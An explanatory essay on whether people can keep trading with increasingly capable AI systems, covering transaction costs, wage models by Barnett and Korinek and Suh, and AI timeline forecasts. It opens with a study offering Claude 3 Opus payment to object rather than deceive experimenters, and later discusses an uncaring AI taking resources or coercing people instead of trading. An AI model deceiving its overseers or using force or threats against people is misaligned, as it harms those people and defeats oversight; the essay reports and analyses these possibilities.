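Researchers have only begun to test whether payment changes what AI systems do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some cases, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. According to Transformer, Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, worked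 just as well without money.

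## When the arrangement breaks down

Trade between people and AI systems can fail in four ways, and people often confuse them when arguing about AI and work. The freelancer who checks invoices can illustrate all four. An hour of her checking saves the firm a quarter of an hour of compute, so the value of her hour depends on the price of renting compute.

- No gains remain. With compute at $40 an hour, her hour saves the firm $10, but instructing her and checking her work costs the firm more than that.
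- Gains remain, but pay is too low to live on. With compute at $4 an hour, she can charge at most $1.
- People lose work although gains exist. With compute at $24 an hour, her hour is worth $6 and she would accept $5, but the law forbids paying anyone less than $8.
- One side takes instead of trading. Someone forces her to check invoices for nothing, or seizes the savings she lives on.

The remedies also differ. Better tools for briefing people could restore lost gains, but they would do little for someone whose work is worth $1 an hour. That person needs another source of income, and a party that is strong enough could still take that income.

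### When dealing with people costs more than it saves

Gains from trade disappear if people and AI systems come to have the same cost ratios. Even if the ratios differ, the costs of working with a slower partner can cancel the gains.

Suppose an AI agent needs someone to compare a supplier's records with a firm's own. The agent could do the job with 30 minutes of compute, which costs $20 at $40 an hour. A person would take an hour and charge $11, so the firm seems to save $9. But the agent has to write instructions, check the answer, and keep its half-finished project ready while it waits, which ties up 5% of its compute for the hour. The second column shows the costs once AI is twice as fast at everything and compute rents for twice as much:

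| | AI at its present speed | AI twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the AI does the job | $20 | $20 |
| Person's fee | $11 | $11 |
| Writing instructions | $2 | $2 |
| Checking the answer | $4 | $4 |
| Waiting for an hour | $2 | $4 |
| Total cost of using the person | $19 | $21 |

As with the handovers in Newman's objection, an equal speedup at every task can end the trade. The person still takes an hour, but an agent that is now twice as fast loses twice as much work while it waits. The agent could avoid some of this loss by saving its work and releasing the chips, but anything that depended on the answer would still be late. People will therefore probably keep jobs that can be ordered in advance for longer than jobs in the middle of a fast project.

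Transaction costs also explain why people don't trade with ants, a common reply to the suggestion that powerful AI systems might trade with people. The reply implies that people don't trade with ants because they are strong enough to take whatever they want. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks this is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects or find leaks in walls, but nobody can take that work by force, and killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

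Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. The colony could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. This trade is impossible because nobody can tell the ants what to do or that they will be paid. Ants may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

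This is a good answer to the saying, but communication can be possible and still cost too much. If the colony replaced an hour of human cleaning worth $30 each day, a device for instructing the ants would be worth using only if it cost less than that to run. People are far easier to instruct than ants, but they may eventually have less to offer AI systems than ants would offer people if the two could talk. Grace points out that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people can.

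### Competing for the same energy and land

Smith's argument from scarce compute relies on a shortage that limits AI but not people, whereas energy and land limit both. Suppose one worker's food, heating and transport take 30 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, and an AI system would need 50 to do the same work. Employing the person saves 20 kilowatt-hours. If the AI system becomes twice as efficient, it needs only 25, and supporting the worker takes five kilowatt-hours more than running the AI system.

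A higher energy price makes the AI system's work more expensive, which lets the worker charge more, but it raises the worker's living costs by a larger amount. The worker's earnings fall short of those costs by 50 cents a day when energy is 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and by $50 a day when it is $10 a kilowatt-hour.

This comparison counts the worker's upkeep as energy used for the work. A person who can pay for food and heating from savings or a pension uses those 30 kilowatt-hours anyway, so hiring that person still saves 25. Shared scarcity is therefore most dangerous to people who depend on wages. Smith's proposed limit on data centres' energy use would help them by keeping AI systems from bidding for all the available energy.

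If an AI system controls the resources and doesn't care about people, taking a resource could be worth more to it than trading, as in Armstrong's example. The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that comparative advantage doesn't imply that people can make better use of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could.

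### Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, who also argued for giving AI systems property rights, wrote a much-debated essay for Epoch AI on how low wages could fall. It concerns AGI in a strong sense, meaning technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new tasks that arise. Each working copy of such an AI system then counts as extra labour in a standard formula for what an economy produces:

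output = technology × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*

"Capital" here means things like factories and roads, and "land" stands for anything that investment can't increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. As in Restrepo's model, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = *a* × technology × labour^(*a* − 1) × capital^*b* × land^*c*

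Because *a* is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage unless something else grows too. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and the wage starts at $200 a day. If the amount of land stays the same, the formula gives:

| Labour, including AI | Capital | Technology | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | $13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | $100 |
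| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | $200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | $100 |

The fall to $13 corresponds to Barnett's short-term worry that AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment and buildings that make labour productive. The world's computing capacity routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project.

In the long-term argument, shown in the last three rows, workers and machines have to share the same land even if capital keeps up. Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett considers rising wages plausible for many years after AGI. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

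In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence in the long run, because people who can't afford food die and labour becomes scarcer. AI workers would remove that limit, and the lowest sustainable wage would then depend on how much energy an AI system needs. Barnett expects AI systems to do more work per unit of energy than people, who tire and forget things.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These odds already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could also have income from investments, governments or charity.

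According to the formula, wages could fall this far, but how likely that is depends on how fast each input grows, which is a matter of judgement. The long-term result also depends on how much land matters. If land's exponent were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would lower the wage by 13% instead of half. In Restrepo's main model, land doesn't limit output at all, and wages stay steady however much compute there is. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models of full automation and concluded that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on the importance of natural resources. They are much more certain that labour's share of income would drop sharply.

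### Replies to Barnett

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives several reasons for expecting wages to hold up. He first objects to treating AI systems as perfect substitutes for people. If they were, an AI system would replace the same number of people in every task, so one that could replace ten software engineers could also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. When the number differs between tasks, more AI labour lets people specialise and produce more.

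Different exchange rates don't guarantee that pay keeps rising. In Restrepo's model, once AI does some of every kind of work, these rates determine what each worker earns, and further growth in compute doesn't raise their pay. Tabarrok also accepts that prices can fall by more than people's output rises.

Another reply is that technology and capital will make people more productive. Farmers still earn a living although food has become much cheaper, because tractors let each of them produce far more. Tabarrok's earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, points out that labour has received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. This is good evidence that automation doesn't always lower wages, but weaker evidence about AGI, because past machines left people with tasks that no machine could do. A reader of that essay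 also objected that AI systems need only be cheaper to run than a person is to keep alive, not free.

Tabarrok's remaining reply is that people own the AI systems and will spend much of the proceeds on things that people make. Google made research far cheaper, but people spent the money they gained on restaurants and healthcare rather than on Google. Human ownership makes some demand for human work likely, but how much depends on who the owners are and what they like. Tabarrok accepts that AI-made status goods in a virtual world could absorb most of people's spending. A different danger is that AI systems could stop getting smarter while robots become good enough to replace many workers but don't make the economy much richer.

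Tabarrok and Barnett disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both think wages could rise for years after AGI, and neither relies on comparative advantage to keep wages above a minimum. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates why it can't with a present-day example: about a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, can't afford a healthy diet, although they, like everyone, have a comparative advantage in something.

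### How wages can fall before full automation

Barnett's argument applies once AI can do every task, but *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages can collapse before then. In its model, tasks differ in how much compute they require. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. Production requires all the tasks, so machines can't make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of their own.

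In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and it is hard to replace one task with more of another. The model's formulas then give the following results, with output and wages both set to 1 before automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

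Automation helps workers at first, because machines do more of the work around them and the tasks left to people become more valuable. Later, workers crowd into so few remaining tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. This happens completely when:

share of tasks machines can do = capital / (capital + labour)

In the example, that point comes when machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. Some workers then go back to tasks that machines also do, and every worker earns what a machine earns. By then, wages have fallen 85% from their peak, even though only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks.

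More capital postpones the fall in wages. With 100 times as much capital as labour, the threshold would be 99%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the numbers they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks faster than that, and keep rising if it shrinks more slowly. Capital in rich countries grows by only a few per cent a year, so in practice wages could collapse at a much slower rate of automation.

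In one simulation, machines become able to do everything within 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before that period ends. In another, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In a third, a burst of automation leaves behind many tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse early but start to rise again around the ninth year, once capital has caught up. A collapse in wages can therefore be temporary, but it may last longer than many workers' savings.

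The outlook for wages is worse if production needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. Even in Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario, where 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, wages peak after about ten years if the fixed input has a 10% share of output. Without the fixed input, wages rise forever.

The model is a better guide to the direction of wages than to how far they would fall. It is built on the assumption that a unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as a worker does, and this assumption determines what workers earn after the collapse. In the model, choosing to keep some jobs human, such as those of judges and priests, could keep labour scarce enough for wages to grow, if there were enough such jobs. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

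### Losing work that would still be worth doing

In these wage models, everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. But in practice, people can lose their jobs even when an employer would gain by hiring them at a wage they would accept.

Minimum wages are one reason the arrangement can break down. Dillon notes that some people with cognitive disabilities already produce less than the minimum wage for an employer, and that very capable AI could put everyone in that position. In the example with compute at $24 an hour, the freelancer's work is worth $6 an hour and the legal minimum is $8. A subsidy of $2 an hour would let the firm hire her without a loss. Abolishing the minimum wage would also let the firm hire her, but at $6 an hour or less, which may be too little to live on.

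The speed of change can have the same effect. People who lose one job may have a comparative advantage in another that they don't yet know how to do. Someone who retrains for a year and then works for three years before AI takes over the new job spends three-quarters of that time working. If the job lasts only six months, the figure is a third, and few people would pay for the course. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizons of AI systems would grow about tenfold during a one-year course, so it would be hard to choose a course.

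In Restrepo's model, workers move to their next-best task at once, so the model leaves out the time it takes to find new work. That delay matters most when AI abilities improve in jumps. People can also lose jobs suddenly once AI systems coordinate well enough for AI-only firms to undercut human ones. In both cases, gains from trade may remain for anyone who can wait long enough to find a new role.

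### Parties that can't refuse

Horses are the usual example of workers whom technology made redundant. According to Dillon, the world's horse population has fallen by 40% since 1890, and Europe's by 90%. Tabarrok attributes this mainly to productivity. Engines were roughly 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, so horses had almost nothing to specialise in. Engines also made transport and food so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep. Horses couldn't switch to new work, as farmers did when they learned to drive tractors.

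*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives a different explanation, which is that horses never traded with anyone. Under the theory, trade makes both sides better off than they would be on their own, but this means something only if each side owns itself and can choose to be left alone. A horse's owner decided what work it did, what it ate and whether to send it to a glue factory.

The post illustrates the difference with David Ricardo's 1817 example. To make one unit each of cloth and wine, England needs 220 hours of work and Portugal needs 170. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they need only 200 and 160 hours, and each still gets a unit of both. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, the dictator would still have the Portuguese make wine, because that saves the most work. But the dictator could keep all the wine and send no cloth, so Portugal would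 work 160 hours for nothing. Comparative advantage determines who makes the wine in both cases, but Portugal benefits only when it can refuse to trade.

In the simplest bargain that Grace imagines with ants, people offer them either a plate of honey or just their lives for leaving the house. Ants that got only their lives would be better off than if people killed them, but no better off than if people had left them alone. An AI system that offered people a deal like the second one would be threatening them, even if both sides preferred the deal to a fight.

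Unlike horses, people own themselves and, for now, the AI systems. But owning oneself does not provide a living, just as a horse that owned itself would still have needed a pasture. A person who is free to refuse a job but has no land, savings or public support can't refuse for long. The right to refuse therefore has to include some means of living without the trade, and competition for energy and land would make those means more expensive.

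For an AI system of roughly human ability, taking what people have is risky, and the earlier calculations about attack and trade show how much it could lose. The risk shrinks as AI systems become stronger. A later review by the horses post's author still held that the conditions for mutual benefit would probably not be met with a superintelligence, since it could force people to work or take what they have. This seems right for a superintelligence that doesn't care about people. It doesn't settle whether people could keep their rights against weaker systems, or against other people who use AI to take from them.

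### How soon, and in what order

The time horizons in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues give one way to estimate how long the intermediate era will last. If the time horizon of public models is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of about 170 hours in September 2027 and a working year in autumn 2028. That wouldn't mean AI could replace a programmer by then, because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

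Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is based largely on METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has sped up. They calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The estimate is weak support for such an early date, because METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

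The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year, so they could move again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that a company would value more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Before the November update, even the group's most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another.

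Other evidence suggests a longer era. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he considers a resulting explosion in ability "far from inevitable", and says a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent it. Epoch AI also warns that the faster progress in programming and mathematics may not extend to other work. Newsroom America cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks.

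Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* cites a median forecast of soon after 2100 for the full automation of labour. That date is probably too late, because the researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress described here. But the question covered every occupation, which is closer to what Barnett's argument requires than a forecast about AI research alone.

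High transaction costs will probably cause problems first, since they can remove people from one task at a time and need no further breakthrough. Sudden job losses could follow wherever AI abilities improve faster than people can retrain. A general fall in wages should take longer, because it requires AI that can do most kinds of work, including physical work, and enough chips and robots to do it. Competition for energy could affect some towns near data centres early, but raising food prices worldwide would take far more growth.

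AI systems could take from people instead of trading with them even while people's work was still valuable. Whether this happens depends on power and on how well the law protects people. A very rapid increase in AI ability would make it more likely, because an AI system could become strong enough to take what it wanted before there were enough robots to replace most workers.

| Condition | What fails | What would show it |
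|---|---|---|
| People and AI systems have the same cost ratios | No gains remain | Firms produce no more when people and AI specialise than when both do every task |
| Instructing, waiting for and checking people costs more than their work saves | No gains remain | Firms stop giving people tasks even when their work costs almost nothing |
| Compute is abundant, and preparing new tasks costs more than AI's work on them is worth | Pay falls towards zero for people who know less than the AI | Chips stand idle while these people look for work |
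| Automation outpaces capital accumulation | Pay may become too low to live on | Wages fall while output and returns on capital rise |
| AI systems outbid people for energy or land | Pay no longer covers living costs | Food, rent and electricity prices rise faster than wages as data centres expand |
| Minimum wages or slow retraining keep people out of worthwhile jobs | People lose work although gains exist | Wage subsidies or short courses quickly bring people back into work |
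| AI-only firms coordinate well enough to undercut human firms | People lose work suddenly | Whole firms close while their workers' skills are still useful elsewhere |
| One side can take what it wants at little risk | Trade gives way to force | People lose property without payment, or can no longer refuse work |
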